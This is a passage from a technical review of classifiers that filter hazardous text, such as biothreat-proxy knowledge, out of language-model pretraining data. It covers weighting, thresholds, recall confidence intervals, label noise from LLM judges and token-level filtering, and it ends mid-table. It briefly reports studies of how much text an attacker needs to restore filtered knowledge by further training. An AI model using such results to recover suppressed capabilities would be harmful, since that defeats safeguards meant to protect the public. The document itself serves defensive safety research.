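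Adding hazardous text from another source changes the class balance and also gives the student new examples. But if most of the added text comes from online forums, the student may learn to associate forum language with hazard, and adjusting the class weights or the threshold cannot correct that.

A developer can also leave the training data alone and lower the threshold. *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (Musayev, 2026) compared these options on 45 binary classification tasks. Choosing the threshold on separate validation data raised F1 by 0.059 on average. Combining the tuned threshold with class weights raised F1 by 0.055, averaged over only three of the four model types. The largest average gain, 0.076, came from combining a tuned threshold with SMOTE, which creates artificial examples of the rare class by interpolating between real ones. But SMOTE hardly helped logistic regression,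 the model closest to a student that puts a linear layer on frozen embeddings. None of the tasks involved text, and 30 of the 45 used synthetic data, so the exact gains may not carry over to a hazard filter.

### How a weight becomes a threshold

Weighting and thresholds have a simple mathematical relationship. Take a group of documents that look the same to the student, and let *p* be the share that are hazardous. If the student gives them all a score of *q*, the average weighted loss is

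−*w* *p* log *q* − (1 − *p*) log (1 − *q*)

The loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to *q* is zero, which happens when *wp* / *q* = (1 − *p*) / (1 − *q*). Solving for *q* gives

*q* = *wp* / (*wp* + 1 − *p*)

With a weight of 1, *q* equals *p* and the student is calibrated. With any other weight, the odds of hazard, *p* / (1 − *p*), are multiplied by *w*. The weighted score exceeds 0.5 when *wp* is greater than 1 − *p*, which is the same as

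*p* > 1 / (1 + *w*)

A weight of 100 with a threshold of 0.5 is therefore equivalent to an unweighted threshold of 1/101, or about 0.0099. A weight of 10 with a threshold of 0.1 is equivalent to an unweighted threshold of about 0.011. *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (2026) uses the same relationship to correct for class imbalance by moving the threshold.

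The formula also shows what priorities a threshold implies. If missing a hazardous document is *w* times as bad as discarding a harmless one, removing a document is worthwhile when its probability of being hazardous exceeds 1 / (1 + *w*). The threshold of 0.0105 that O'Brien and colleagues chose corresponds to a weight of about 94, close to the weight of 100 that Maini and colleagues used on unsafe examples when they trained the larger encoders for *Safety Pretraining*.

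The match is partly a coincidence, because the figures are probabilities of different things. O'Brien and colleagues' labels concern biothreat proxy knowledge, while Maini and colleagues' unsafe class includes even text with mild profanity. A 1 percent chance that a document contains biothreat proxy knowledge is a much better reason to remove it than a 1 percent chance that it belongs to that unsafe class.

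The training sets also differ from the corpora. A third of O'Brien and colleagues' training documents were hazardous, compared with about 11 percent of the web pages that reached their student. If the two collections differed only in their share of hazardous documents, the odds implied by the student's scores would be about four times too high for those pages. A score of 0.0105 would then correspond to a true probability of about 0.0026, or a weight of nearly 380. The collections also contain different kinds of text, so this correction is only rough.

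The same problem affects any student trained on balanced classes. Emami Gohari and colleagues trained their quality filter on 400,000 documents, half good and half bad. If one document in a thousand in the corpus is hazardous, a hazard classifier trained on an equal split and used with a threshold of 0.5 would behave like an unweighted student with a threshold of 0.001.

Maini and colleagues' student assigns one of six scores, from 0 to 5. If it picks the most probable score, the threshold produced by a weight of 100 on scores 1 to 5 depends on how the probability of harm is spread across those scores. The threshold is 0.0099 when all of that probability falls on one score. It rises to 1/21, or about 0.048, when the probability is spread evenly over all five, because each score is compared with 0 separately.

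All of these calculations assume that the student would be calibrated without weights. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. It reports on students trained to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. Among students trained on human labels, 2 to 14 percent of errors had a confidence above 0.90, compared with 11 to 39 percent among those trained on labels from two language models. The second group trained on about 6.5 times as many comments, which may explain some of the difference. Even a threshold of 0.01 will miss a hazardous document if the student is confident enough that it is harmless.

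A threshold is usually more convenient than a weight because the developer can change it without retraining. Weighting may still be better for a small student that can't model all the data well, since it makes errors on hazardous documents count more during training. Weighting matters less for a student that fits every training label almost perfectly, because the loss is then near zero with any weight.

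### The Safety Pretraining classifier

Maini and colleagues' filter combines most of these methods. GPT-4o-mini scored a sample of FineWeb pages from 0 to 5 for harmful content, and the researchers held some of these pages back for testing. For training, they used 30,000 randomly chosen FineWeb documents and added 9,000 toxic ones: 3,000 from 4chan (125 for each of 24 categories of unsafe content), 3,000 from the ToxiGen dataset, and 3,000 from a collection of comments that people had labelled toxic.

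They compared five encoders, each with an added layer that predicts one of the six scores. For the larger encoders, they trained only this layer at first and then the whole model, because the layer's random starting values can otherwise distort what the encoder has already learned. Treating the scores as separate classes worked better than predicting a number and rounding it.

A weight of 100 does far more than balance the classes. Even if every FineWeb document had a score of 0, there would be 9,000 unsafe examples and 30,000 safe ones, and a weight of 3.3 would balance them. At 100, the unsafe examples count at least 30 times as much in total as the safe ones. Maini and colleagues say they chose weights that favoured recall over F1, so the weight reflects how much they wanted to avoid missing unsafe text.

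They also prompted several language models to score documents directly, and rejected the Llama models because they overestimated harm. The final filter runs both Qwen 2.5 7B and a small encoder, gte-base, and takes the higher score. Qwen has about 50 times as many parameters as gte-base and scores every document, so this filter is only partly distilled.

| Classifier | Parameters | F1 over six scores | Recall at 1 or more | Recall at 3 or more |
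|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic-embed-m | 109 million | 0.40 | 79.9% | 57.0% |
| gte-base | 137 million | 0.41 | 77.5% | 68.2% |
| gte-large | 434 million | 0.45 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| multilingual-e5-large | 560 million | 0.39 | 92.1% | 52.3% |
| Arctic-embed-l | 568 million | 0.44 | 88.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, prompted | 7 billion | 0.35 | 89.4% | 52.3% |
| Llama 3.1, prompted | 8 billion | 0.33 | 90.1% | 78.1% |
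| Higher of Qwen and gte-base | | 0.36 | 95.4% | 74.8% |
| Llama Guard | 8 billion | | 10.4% | 26.5% |
| Profanity checker | | | 3.1% | 9.3% |

Recall at 3 or more is the share of documents GPT-4o-mini scored 3 or higher that the classifier also scored 3 or higher. These figures measure how closely the classifier matches GPT-4o-mini. Llama Guard, a safety classifier built for conversations, and the profanity checker, which looks for offensive words, missed most of these documents.

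The three larger encoders had higher recall than the two smaller ones at a score of 1 or more, but not at 3 or more. The weight probably explains part of this pattern, because it applies equally to every score above 0. It therefore moves the boundary between safe and unsafe documents but not the boundary between a 2 and a 3. A developer who wanted to remove only documents with a score of 3 or more would need to weight those scores more heavily. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the weight, because the encoders also differed in size and training time, and Maini and colleagues do not give the weight for the smaller ones.

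Taking the higher of the gte-base and Qwen scores raised recall at 1 or more to 95.4 percent, but independent errors would have raised it further. The published recalls are consistent with a test set containing 453 documents that GPT-4o-mini had scored 1 or more. If that count is right, gte-base missed 102 of them, Qwen missed 48, and both missed 21. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed only about 11.

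The combined filter had higher recall but a lower F1 than gte-base alone, and Maini and colleagues note that it often gave unsafe scores to safe documents. They don't report precision at either cut-off. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* later found a high rate of false alarms among the classifier's most severe labels.

The number of training labels is also uncertain. The abstract mentions 10,000 examples labelled by GPT-4, but the appendix lists the 39,000 described above, and Maini and colleagues don't explain the difference. The classifier they released is also based on gte-large, although the filter used gte-base. We therefore can't tell from their paper how many labels such a classifier needs.

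### How many labels are enough

Published estimates of how many labels a small classifier needs range from about 15 to 500,000. *Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models* (2024) describes small content-safety classifiers that exceeded GPT-4o's F1 of 0.82 after training on 15 examples. *Determinants of Training Corpus Size for Clinical Text Classification* (2026) concludes that 600 gold labels may be enough to classify medical records, and that cleaning the text or isolating the relevant passages might help more than adding labels. In *Judging Quality Across Languages*, Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025) found that their student models for rating educational quality stopped improving at about 500,000 labels. They drew the labels evenly from 35 languages, so each language had only about 14,000.

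These numbers differ so widely partly because the tasks differ. A pretrained encoder or language model may already represent the difference between an insult and an ordinary sentence, in which case a few examples are enough to train a classifier on it. Training one to distinguish two kinds of virology paper probably takes many more.

Hakimi and colleagues provide a learning curve, which shows how performance changes with the number of labels. The students below were trained on GPT-5.2's labels and tested against human labels. F1 is for the hostile comments.

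| Training labels | F1 with ModernGBERT | Average F1 over four encoders |
|---|---|---|
| 530, chosen at random | 0.535 | 0.555 |
| 3,800 | 0.635 | 0.613 |
| 24,774 | 0.656 | 0.619 |

The first sevenfold increase in labels helped much more than the next increase of about the same size. One encoder got worse with the largest set, falling from 0.609 to 0.560. The researchers had selected the 3,800 comments to contain a larger share of hostile ones than the full pool, which was about 22 percent hostile. The number of hostile examples therefore grew more slowly than the total, which may be one reason the second increase helped less.

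*SeaAlert* (2026) reports a similar curve for maritime distress messages, with little improvement after the first half of the training data. The training and test messages were synthetic and came from the same generator. Such a curve may flatten because additional generated messages add little variety, even if the student still has much to learn about real messages.

More labels also can't fully make up for lower label quality. In *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026), students trained on 1,497 human labels scored 2.9 to 3.3 points higher in F1 than students trained on the same number of language-model labels. With 11,451 model labels, the gap was still 1.1 to 2.3 points, but many developers would accept that difference because the model labels cost less than 70 cents in total. *Can Frontier LLMs Replace Annotators in Biomedical Text Mining?* (2025) found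 a larger gap in classifying cancer papers. A student trained on expert labels reached an F1 of 0.873, compared with 0.817 for one trained on a larger set of model labels. On a second task, finding relationships between chemicals and diseases, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.650 and 0.646.

The total number of labels used to train a hazard filter means little unless the number of hazardous documents is also given, because labels on hazardous documents mostly determine recall. At a prevalence of one in a thousand, a random sample of 500,000 contains about 500 hazardous documents, the same as a balanced set of 1,000. Labels on harmless documents mostly determine the false-positive rate, and the larger sample has an advantage there because its harmless documents are far more varied, so the student learns to pass more kinds of ordinary text.

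Variety matters for hazardous documents too. Only a tenth of O'Brien and colleagues' hazardous examples were web pages, and doubling the number of rewritten papers might do little to improve the student's performance on web pages. A developer can test this by plotting three learning curves, one adding only hazardous web pages, another only rewritten papers, and a third only harmless pages. None of the learning curves above is for a hazard filter, so it is unclear where a hazard filter's curve would level off.

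### How precisely a test measures recall

Hazardous documents also limit how well a developer can measure the student. Only they count towards recall, so a test set with 50,000 harmless documents and 50 hazardous ones provides 50 observations. If the student catches a share *r* of *n* hazardous documents, a standard 95 percent confidence interval, known as the Wilson interval, is

(*r* + *z*² / 2*n* ± *z* √(*r*(1 − *r*) / *n* + *z*² / 4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*² / *n*)

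with *z* equal to 1.96. The table shows the interval when the measured recall is 90 percent, and how many random documents someone would have to label to find enough hazardous ones at a prevalence of one in a thousand.

| Hazardous test documents | 95% interval for recall | Random documents to label |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% to 98% | 10,000 |
| 50 | 79% to 96% | 50,000 |
| 200 | 85% to 93% | 200,000 |
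| 1,000 | 88% to 92% | 1,000,000 |

With 50 hazardous documents, the developer can't tell whether the filter misses one in five or one in twenty-five. In the corpus of 410 million documents with the same prevalence, the filter could miss from about 18,000 to 88,000 hazardous documents.

Maini and colleagues' recalls for documents scoring 3 or more are consistent with a test set containing 151 such documents. With that many, the combined filter's recall of 74.8 percent has an interval of 67 to 81 percent, which overlaps the interval of 60 to 75 percent for gte-base alone. Despite the overlap, the combined filter catches everything gte-base catches and may catch more, because it never scores a document lower than gte-base does. When two classifiers are tested on the same documents, comparing their results document by document is more precise than comparing their intervals.

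Even a student that misses nothing must be tested on at least 59 hazardous documents to show with 95 percent confidence that its recall exceeds 95 percent, and on at least 299 to show that it exceeds 99 percent. These figures assume that the test documents are independent and drawn at random from the hazardous documents in the corpus. A test set made of rewritten papers, or of pages that a keyword list selected, gives a narrow interval for recall on documents of that kind, which may differ from recall on the corpus.

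### Choosing the threshold

Developers have used several rules to set a threshold, and O'Brien and colleagues based theirs on how much data it would remove. They chose 0.0105 because it filtered about 5 percent of the second-stage training mixture, and they limited tuning to avoid overfitting. A threshold of 0.5 would have removed 2.02 percent, about 2.6 million fewer documents than 0.0105 did. Setting the threshold by the share removed shows how much data is lost but does not directly measure recall.

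Another option is to choose the threshold that maximises F1 on validation data, as Musayev did. This treats precision and recall as equally important, which few developers of hazard filters would want. It also becomes unreliable when hazardous documents are rare. In Musayev's experiments, tuning raised F1 by 0.120 when the common class was 15 to 40 times as large as the rare one, but by only 0.045 when it was more than 100 times as large. Musayev suggests that the more imbalanced validation sets contained too few rare examples to locate the best threshold. Calibration error did not predict how much tuning would help, so a developer should not skip tuning just because the student appears well calibrated.

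A developer can instead set a recall target. With 50 hazardous validation documents and a target of 95 percent, the student can miss at most two, so the document with the third-lowest score determines the threshold. One unusual page or wrong label could change the threshold a lot. The developer should measure recall on different documents, because the threshold was chosen to meet the target on the first set.

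Li and colleagues built the most cautious published filter for *LittleLearner*, a corpus of text for children up to fifth grade. They set it so that almost no advanced documents passed, and on two test collections it kept only 35 to 42 percent of the documents they wanted. They could accept this loss because FineWeb-Edu had far more text than their small models needed. A developer training a large general model couldn't discard most of the harmless biology in the corpus so easily.

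*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* compared thresholds more directly, by training a separate 521-million-parameter model on the corpus filtered at each threshold. The thresholds removed between 3 and 50 percent of all tokens. The researchers then measured how well each model predicted medical text, which they wanted it not to learn, and biology text, which they wanted to preserve. This method shows how each threshold affects the trained model, but it requires a training run for every threshold and a domain in which small models learn enough to show a difference.

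Labeling documents with scores close to a proposed threshold takes much less work. If a student is calibrated, about one in a hundred documents with a score of 0.01 should be hazardous. A judge can label 1,000 of them, and an expert can check those it flags, which should number about ten. If the expert confirms 50 hazardous documents, the threshold is probably too high. If the expert confirms none, the developer is discarding harmless text for little benefit and can raise the threshold. Like uncertainty sampling, this check doesn't reveal hazardous documents with much lower scores.

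## Learning from a judge's mistakes

A judge that labels a million documents gets some of them wrong, and the training data doesn't mark which ones. Suppose a thousand of the documents are vaccine papers that the student can barely tell apart. If the judge wrongly flags 20 of them at random, the student trains on 980 harmless labels and 20 hazardous ones, and learns to score such papers at about 0.02. If the judge flags every paper that mentions anthrax, the student learns to do the same. More labels help the student average out random errors, but they also make it reproduce systematic errors more reliably.

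### When errors don't depend on content

The simplest model of label noise assumes that a judge's chance of error depends only on whether the document is hazardous. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues analysed this case, known as class-conditional noise, in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013). Let *a* be the share of harmless documents that the judge wrongly labels hazardous, and *b* the share of hazardous documents that it wrongly labels harmless. Take a group of documents that look the same to the student, and let *p* be the share that are truly hazardous. The judge flags 1 − *b* of the hazardous ones and *a* of the harmless ones, so the share with a hazardous label is

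noisy probability = (1 − *b*)*p* + *a*(1 − *p*) = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*p*

This is a straight line in *p* that slopes upwards as long as *a* + *b* is less than 1, so documents that are more likely to be hazardous are also more likely to be labeled hazardous. Given enough noisy labels, a student ranks documents in the same order as it would with perfect labels.

The right threshold does change. To remove documents whose true probability is above *t*, the developer must set the threshold on the noisy scores to *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*t*. If *a* is 2 percent and *b* is 10 percent, a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.46, which hardly matters. But O'Brien and colleagues' threshold of 0.0105 would become 0.029. A developer who left it at 0.0105 would remove the whole corpus, because even a certainly harmless document has a noisy probability of 0.02.

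The same error rates have a large effect on the labels themselves when hazardous documents are rare. The table shows 10,000 documents, 1 percent of them hazardous.

| | Labelled hazardous | Labelled harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The judge labels 97.9 percent of the documents correctly, but 198 of the 288 documents it labels hazardous, or 69 percent, are not hazardous. Even if it caught every hazardous document, 66 percent of the documents it labeled hazardous would not be.

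A student can still learn from these labels. The judge flags a hazardous document with probability 0.90 and a harmless one with probability 0.02. A student that can tell the two kinds apart can learn these probabilities, and any threshold between them separates the documents perfectly. It needs enough examples of each kind, because a flexible student with only a few may memorise the wrong labels.

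A developer who tested that perfect student against fresh labels from the same judge would think it was poor. The student would flag all 100 hazardous documents, but the judge would have labelled only 90 of them hazardous, so the student's apparent precision would be 90 percent. Its apparent recall would be 31 percent, because it would flag only 90 of the 288 documents the judge labelled hazardous.

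Estimates of prevalence are just as sensitive to errors in *a*. The judge labels 2.88 percent of the documents hazardous, and rearranging the formula gives the true prevalence, (0.0288 − 0.02) / 0.88 = 0.01. But a developer who believed that *a* was 1 percent would calculate a prevalence of 2.1 percent, more than twice the true figure.

Searching for hazardous documents before labelling them makes the labels more trustworthy as well as more useful. Llama 3.3 70B labelled 11.4 percent of the keyword-matched pages in *Deep Ignorance* as hazardous. If it had the error rates in the example, only about 16 percent of those hazardous labels would be wrong. The real figure could be higher, because harmless pages that match a list of virology terms are harder to judge than harmless pages in general.

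### When errors depend on content

Judges find some subjects harder than others. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, let both error rates vary with the document *x*:

noisy probability(*x*) = *a*(*x*) + (1 − *a*(*x*) − *b*(*x*)) *p*(*x*)

The ranking can now go wrong. Suppose the judge flags 60 percent of news reports about anthrax attacks, none of which are hazardous. Suppose also that half the posts on some forum describe a hazardous method in everyday language, and that the judge misses 60 percent of these and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others. The news reports then have a noisy probability of 0.60 and the forum posts 0.21, so no threshold removes the posts and keeps the news. Adding labels from the same judge only trains the student to reproduce this wrong order more reliably.

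Menon and colleagues prove two more reassuring results, but neither fits a hazard filter well. One applies when the judge is equally likely to err in either direction on any given document, with an error rate *f*(*x*) below one half. A document's true probability then exceeds 0.5 exactly when its noisy probability does, even though *f* varies between documents. At any other threshold *t*, the matching noisy threshold is

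*t* + *f*(*x*)(1 − 2*t*)

which is different for each document. With *t* at 0.01, it is 0.059 for a document that the judge gets wrong 5 percent of the time and 0.015 for one that it gets wrong 0.5 percent of the time. Hazard filters often use thresholds this low, and a developer can't set a separate one for each document without knowing *f*.

The other result is that, under some further conditions, the ranking survives when a judge errs mostly on ambiguous documents, where *p* is close to 0.5, and less often as documents become more clear-cut. Menon and colleagues consider this pattern of errors a reasonable description of human annotators. They tested it on images of handwritten sixes and sevens, discarding the most ambiguous images and then flipping labels more often for those closer to the boundary. With 16 percent of the training labels flipped, an ordinary regression still classified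 98.7 percent of test images correctly. With 39 percent flipped, its accuracy fell to 82.6 percent, compared with 87.7 percent for a method suited to this kind of noise.

### Judges that see danger everywhere

Language-model judges also misjudge documents far from the boundary. When Maini and colleagues tried small Llama models as judges of harmful content, the models often gave a 4 or 5 out of 5 to pages that both GPT-4o-mini and human reviewers had scored 0.

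One of these pages described a student's homemade sunglasses, which used a light sensor and a motor to lower a shade in bright sun. It opened with a joke about the earth ending in a ball of fire and a glowing object in the sky sending out radiation. Llama 3.1 8B scored the page 4, citing a suggestion of self-harm and possible exposure to radiation. A smaller Llama model scored a page about drier summers 3, citing financial advice and harmful activity. A small Qwen model scored a page of Christmas worksheets for kindergarten 3, citing illegal activity.

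These mistakes might affect a student model in different ways. The sunglasses score seems to come from taking alarming words literally, and a student could easily learn to treat such words as signs of harm. Nothing in the worksheets obviously suggests a crime, so that error may be closer to random noise, which a student could average out. Three examples are too few to show how common each kind of mistake is.

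The way Maini and colleagues collected the scores may have contributed to the over-scoring. About a quarter of the Llama models' answers broke the required format, so the team wrote the start of each answer in that format for the model to continue. This left room for a short reason but not for any reasoning beforehand. The team noticed the over-scoring after this change but doesn't report testing whether the change caused it.

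A similar bias can affect long documents. Maini and colleagues' encoders couldn't process a long page at once, so the team split it into chunks and used the highest chunk score for the whole page. If an encoder wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless chunks, and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag about 18 percent of harmless 20-chunk pages. A student trained on these labels could learn to treat length as a sign of danger.

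O'Brien and colleagues deliberately made their judge cautious by telling it to answer "hazardous" in borderline cases. If the judge follows that instruction well, its extra false positives are all close to the boundary, and they move the boundary without otherwise changing the ranking. The filter then removes more borderline papers but still keeps clearly harmless text, such as articles about sunglasses.

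Refusals create a bias in the other direction if the developer handles them badly. Suppose that in the example of 10,000 documents, the judge refuses to label 20 of the 100 hazardous documents and 20 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Half of the refused documents are hazardous, compared with 1 percent of the whole set. Dropping them would remove a fifth of the hazardous examples. Software that records any answer other than "yes" as harmless would do more damage, because it would train the student to label such documents harmless. Recording refusals as hazardous would add only 20 false positives, and an expert could read all 40 refused documents in under an hour.

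### What each remedy assumes

Natarajan and colleagues correct for noise by changing the loss. For a document that the judge labelled hazardous, the corrected loss is

[(1 − *a*) × (loss if hazardous) − *b* × (loss if harmless)] / (1 − *a* − *b*)

For a document labeled harmless, *a* and *b* swap, and so do the two losses. Averaged over the judge's random errors, the corrected loss equals the ordinary loss on the true label. In the example, each hazardous label counts as slightly more than one hazardous document, and each harmless label subtracts a small fraction of one. The 288 hazardous labels add about 321 and the 9,712 harmless labels subtract about 221, leaving the true count of 100. On a synthetic dataset, Natarajan and colleagues kept accuracy above 88 percent with 40 percent of the labels corrupted.

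This method assumes that the judge's error rates don't depend on a document's content and that the developer knows both rates. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019), which proposes an alternative, calls the need to know them the bottleneck that keeps such methods from being used in practice. Liu and Tao (2014), in *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting*, estimate the rates from the noisy labels. A document's noisy probability can't fall below *a*, so if some documents are certainly harmless, the lowest noisy probability is *a*. A web corpus has plenty of recipes and football reports that could serve as these documents. But if the judge errs more often on virology than on recipes, the lowest noisy probability gives only its error rate on recipes.

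A developer with gold labels can measure the judge's error rates separately for each subject. For example, the developer could run the judge on the general biology papers in O'Brien and colleagues' training set to estimate its false-positive rate where errors are probably most common, then correct the loss separately for biology and for other subjects. This correction would still not account for error patterns within biology, such as the judge flagging every mention of anthrax.

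*Confident Learning* (2019) looks for individual labels that are probably wrong. The developer trains a classifier on part of the noisy data, scores the rest, and repeats this until every document has a score from a classifier that didn't train on it. A document labelled safe is suspect if its hazard score is at least as high as the average hazard score of documents labelled hazardous, and vice versa. Counting the suspect documents also gives an estimate of the error rates.

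In the example, documents labelled hazardous have an average hazard score of 0.295, because the 198 false positives pull it down. The ten hazardous documents with harmless labels score 0.90, above that average, so the method finds all of them. It also finds the 198 false positives. Real scores vary much more, so the results would not be this clean.

Confident learning depends on the order of the scores, not their exact values, so poor calibration alone doesn't ruin it. But it assumes that label errors don't depend on a document's content, and its estimates are less reliable for classes with few examples. If the classifier has learned the judge's mistake about anthrax, its scores will agree with the wrong labels, and those labels won't look suspect. The method may also mark a correct label as an error when a document is hazardous in an unusual way, such as the only forum post among hundreds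 of papers. Having someone read the suspect documents is safer than deleting them automatically, which could remove the rare examples that were hardest to find.

Soft labels reduce random error but don't correct bias. If the judge would label 60 percent of a certain kind of document hazardous, the developer needs 24 yes-or-no labels to estimate that share with a standard error of 10 percentage points, while a single accurate soft label gives the share directly. This works only if the judge's uncertainty is informative, and in the *LittleLearner* project the judge's stated confidence was not. If a judge is confident that robotic sunglasses encourage self-harm, its soft label will be just as wrong as a hard one.

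Requiring two judges to agree relies on their errors being independent. If they were, two judges with the error rates in the example would both wrongly flag only 4 of the 9,900 harmless documents, and both would flag 81 of the 100 hazardous ones. The share of hazardous labels that are wrong would fall from 69 to 5 percent. But if the judges shared half of their false positives, both would flag 99 harmless documents, and 55 percent of the hazardous labels would be wrong. In either case, the share of hazardous documents labeled harmless would rise from 10 to 19 percent. Developers who care most about recall might prefer to label a document hazardous if either judge flags it and deal with the false positives afterwards.

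Expert relabelling makes the weakest assumption, that the expert is right, but the developer must choose which documents the expert reads. At low prevalence, the documents that the judge labelled hazardous are an excellent choice. In the example, an expert who read all 288 of them would correct 198 of the judge's 208 errors, whereas 288 documents drawn at random would contain about six errors. The ten hazardous documents that the judge missed are much harder to find, because they are among 9,712 documents labelled harmless. The expert could read the ones that a student scores as likely to be hazardous, but this finds only errors on which the student and the judge disagree. If the student has learned to miss the same kinds of documents as the judge, the expert can find those errors only by reading a random sample.

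### Labels for single tokens

Rathi and Radford tested several kinds of bad labels in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. Their method filters individual tokens and keeps the rest of the document. In one version, the unwanted tokens stay in the language model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces them.

They used medical knowledge as the proxy because their largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters and would have shown little sign of dangerous abilities even without a filter. They counted symptoms, treatments, human physiology and virology as medical, but not public health, psychology or general biochemistry.

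Nobody had labels for single tokens, so Rathi and Radford made them in four steps, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that rewrites a language model's internal activations, which are long lists of numbers with no obvious meaning, as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Many features respond to a recognisable subject.

1. They took an existing sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, with about 16,000 features.
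2. Claude 3.5 Haiku described what each feature responds to, and Claude Sonnet 4 decided which descriptions were medical. After discarding features with unreliable descriptions, they had 600.
3. They labelled a token medical if at least two of these features responded to it unusually strongly, at four standard deviations above their average.
4. They extended the label to neighbouring tokens with any response on a medical feature, and repeated this until nothing changed. In a phrase such as "insert the catheter", the label could then cover all three words.

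A student model with a few hundred million parameters then learned to reproduce the sparse autoencoder's labels from 8.2 million tokens in 128,000 documents, half of them medical. Its F1 against those labels on web text was 0.894. A second student of the same design, trained on labels from Claude Sonnet 4 to classify whole documents, reached 0.941. The two scores measure agreement with different teachers on different tasks, so they don't show that the document student was the better filter.

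The token student was a better filter than the document student. A 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on token-filtered text predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered text with about 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering brought the model's scores on two sets of medical exam questions close to chance. Token filtering worked better partly because medical tokens were scattered across most documents. Only about 23 percent of documents had none, and in the documents that the document student flagged, only half of the tokens were medical according to the sparse autoencoder.

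### What happened with worse labels

To simulate a less accurate student, Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the token student's decisions before filtering the corpus. The student's error rate, measured against the sparse autoencoder's labels, was already 11 percent, and flipping 5 percent of its decisions would raise it to about 15 percent. Even a small increase from 11 percent made the filter much less effective, though further errors made less difference once the rate was high.

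This doesn't contradict the idea that random errors average out, because these errors came at a different stage. Random errors in a student's training labels can cancel out before the student filters the corpus. The errors in this experiment were in the filtering decisions themselves, and they can't cancel out because each one leaves a medical token in the text that the language model trains on. The experiment therefore shows how much a filter's accuracy matters, but not how much label noise a student can tolerate.

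Rathi and Radford also found that lowering the student's threshold can offset poor accuracy. A low threshold removes nearly all the medical text and much of the other text. A large enough model can still learn other subjects from what remains, though every model lost some general ability. They conclude that even a bad classifier can make a good filter, given enough compute for training. But they tested this by changing the threshold of their best student, not by using a bad one. The conclusion is plausible for a student whose scores are noisy but roughly in the right order. It wouldn't hold for a student that scores some hazardous documents as low as recipes, since a threshold low enough to catch them would remove too much harmless text.

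Two further experiments did put errors in the training labels. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 labelled whole sentences or documents and every token got the label of the text it was in, so ordinary words in a medical document were labelled medical. Students trained on these coarse labels were only slightly worse at identifying medical tokens than students trained on token labels, and somewhat worse as filters, particularly for larger models. The coarse labels probably worked this well because an ordinary word appears in both medical and non-medical documents, so its wrong labels largely cancel out, while a word like "catheter" appears mostly in medical ones.

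*NExT-Guard* (2026), a system for detecting unsafe text as a model writes it, combines both kinds of label. It marks a token unsafe only if a relevant feature responds to the token and the whole text is labeled unsafe. This removes false positives from safe texts, but not from harmless sentences in unsafe ones.

In the other experiment, Rathi and Radford trained a weak classifier on top of a 13-million-parameter model, used it to label half of the training set, and trained their usual, larger student on those labels. The token-level student was more accurate than its weak teacher, but the document-level student was consistently less accurate than its own teacher.

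The cause is not established, but the amount of data is one possible explanation. The token student could train on about 4 million labels and the document student on about 64,000. Both had around 1,800 adjustable weights, so the token student had over 2,000 labels per weight, compared with about 36 for the document student. These ratios overstate the difference because tokens from the same document are not independent, but the token student still had much more data with which to average out errors.

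The errors probably differ as well. A weak model may misjudge the word "virus" in one sentence and get it right in the next, depending on how much of the context it uses. A larger student that uses context better can treat such mistakes as noise. When the weak model misjudges a whole document, it has already combined evidence from every sentence, so its errors are more likely to affect a whole type of document. The larger student would learn those errors as if they were correct labels. The document task may also have been easy enough that the weak teacher left little room for improvement.

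One could separate these explanations by training the token student on only 64,000 tokens, each from a different document. If it still outperformed its teacher, the number of labels would not be the reason.

### From medicine to hazards

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) provides a partial check from another laboratory. It studies a way to suppress medical knowledge further during pretraining, and includes token filtering for comparison. Glarou and Jaggi measured how much medical text an attacker needed to bring each filtered model back to the unfiltered model's level. Undoing token filtering took 1.26 times as much text as undoing document filtering at 113 million parameters, and 2.16 times as much at about a billion. This advantage grows with model size, but it looks modest beside the gap between 1/30 and 1/7,000 of the compute. The two papers use different measures, however, and neither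 tests a real hazard.

Medicine is also much more common than hazardous knowledge. The document student flagged 18 percent of documents as medical, compared with an estimate of about 1 percent for biothreat proxy knowledge in the *Deep Ignorance* corpus. At 18 percent prevalence and with the error rates from the worked example, only about 9 percent of the medical labels would be wrong. A weak judge of a rare hazard would give its student far more false positives to average out and fewer true examples to learn from.

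Coarse labels might also work less well for hazards. They work when the unwanted text has its own vocabulary, as medical text does. A dangerous protocol and a routine one can share nearly every word and differ only in a temperature or the order of the steps. The tokens that make a protocol dangerous may not look hazardous on their own, and a sparse autoencoder may have no feature for them. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that autoencoders trained on small models might lack the features that harder subjects need.

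The most important difference may be the source of the errors. In the weak-teacher experiment, teacher and student came from the same model family, and both ultimately learned from the same definition of medicine. The teacher's errors came from its limited ability, so a more able student could correct them. A judge that misreads a rubric, or doesn't know which step of a method matters, makes a different kind of error. A larger student trained only on that judge's labels has no other source for the rubric's meaning, so it would probably learn the misreading more accurately than a smaller one.

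## Choosing the student's architecture

Developers have built student classifiers of four kinds: linear word models such as fastText, small heads on frozen embeddings, fully fine-tuned encoders, and small generative models that write out a label. The choice affects how many operations a scan of the corpus takes and how much of each document the student reads. It also limits which differences between documents the student can learn, however good its labels are. Two invented sentences about making cheese illustrate this limit:

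- My grandmother added the vinegar after the milk boiled, not before.
- My grandmother did not note whether she added the vinegar before or after the milk boiled.

The longer sentence contains every word of the shorter one, but a cook can learn the method only from the shorter one. A hazard filter must likewise distinguish a paper that gives a working step from an article that mentions the step without explaining it.

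| Student | Operations per token | Text it reads | What it can use |
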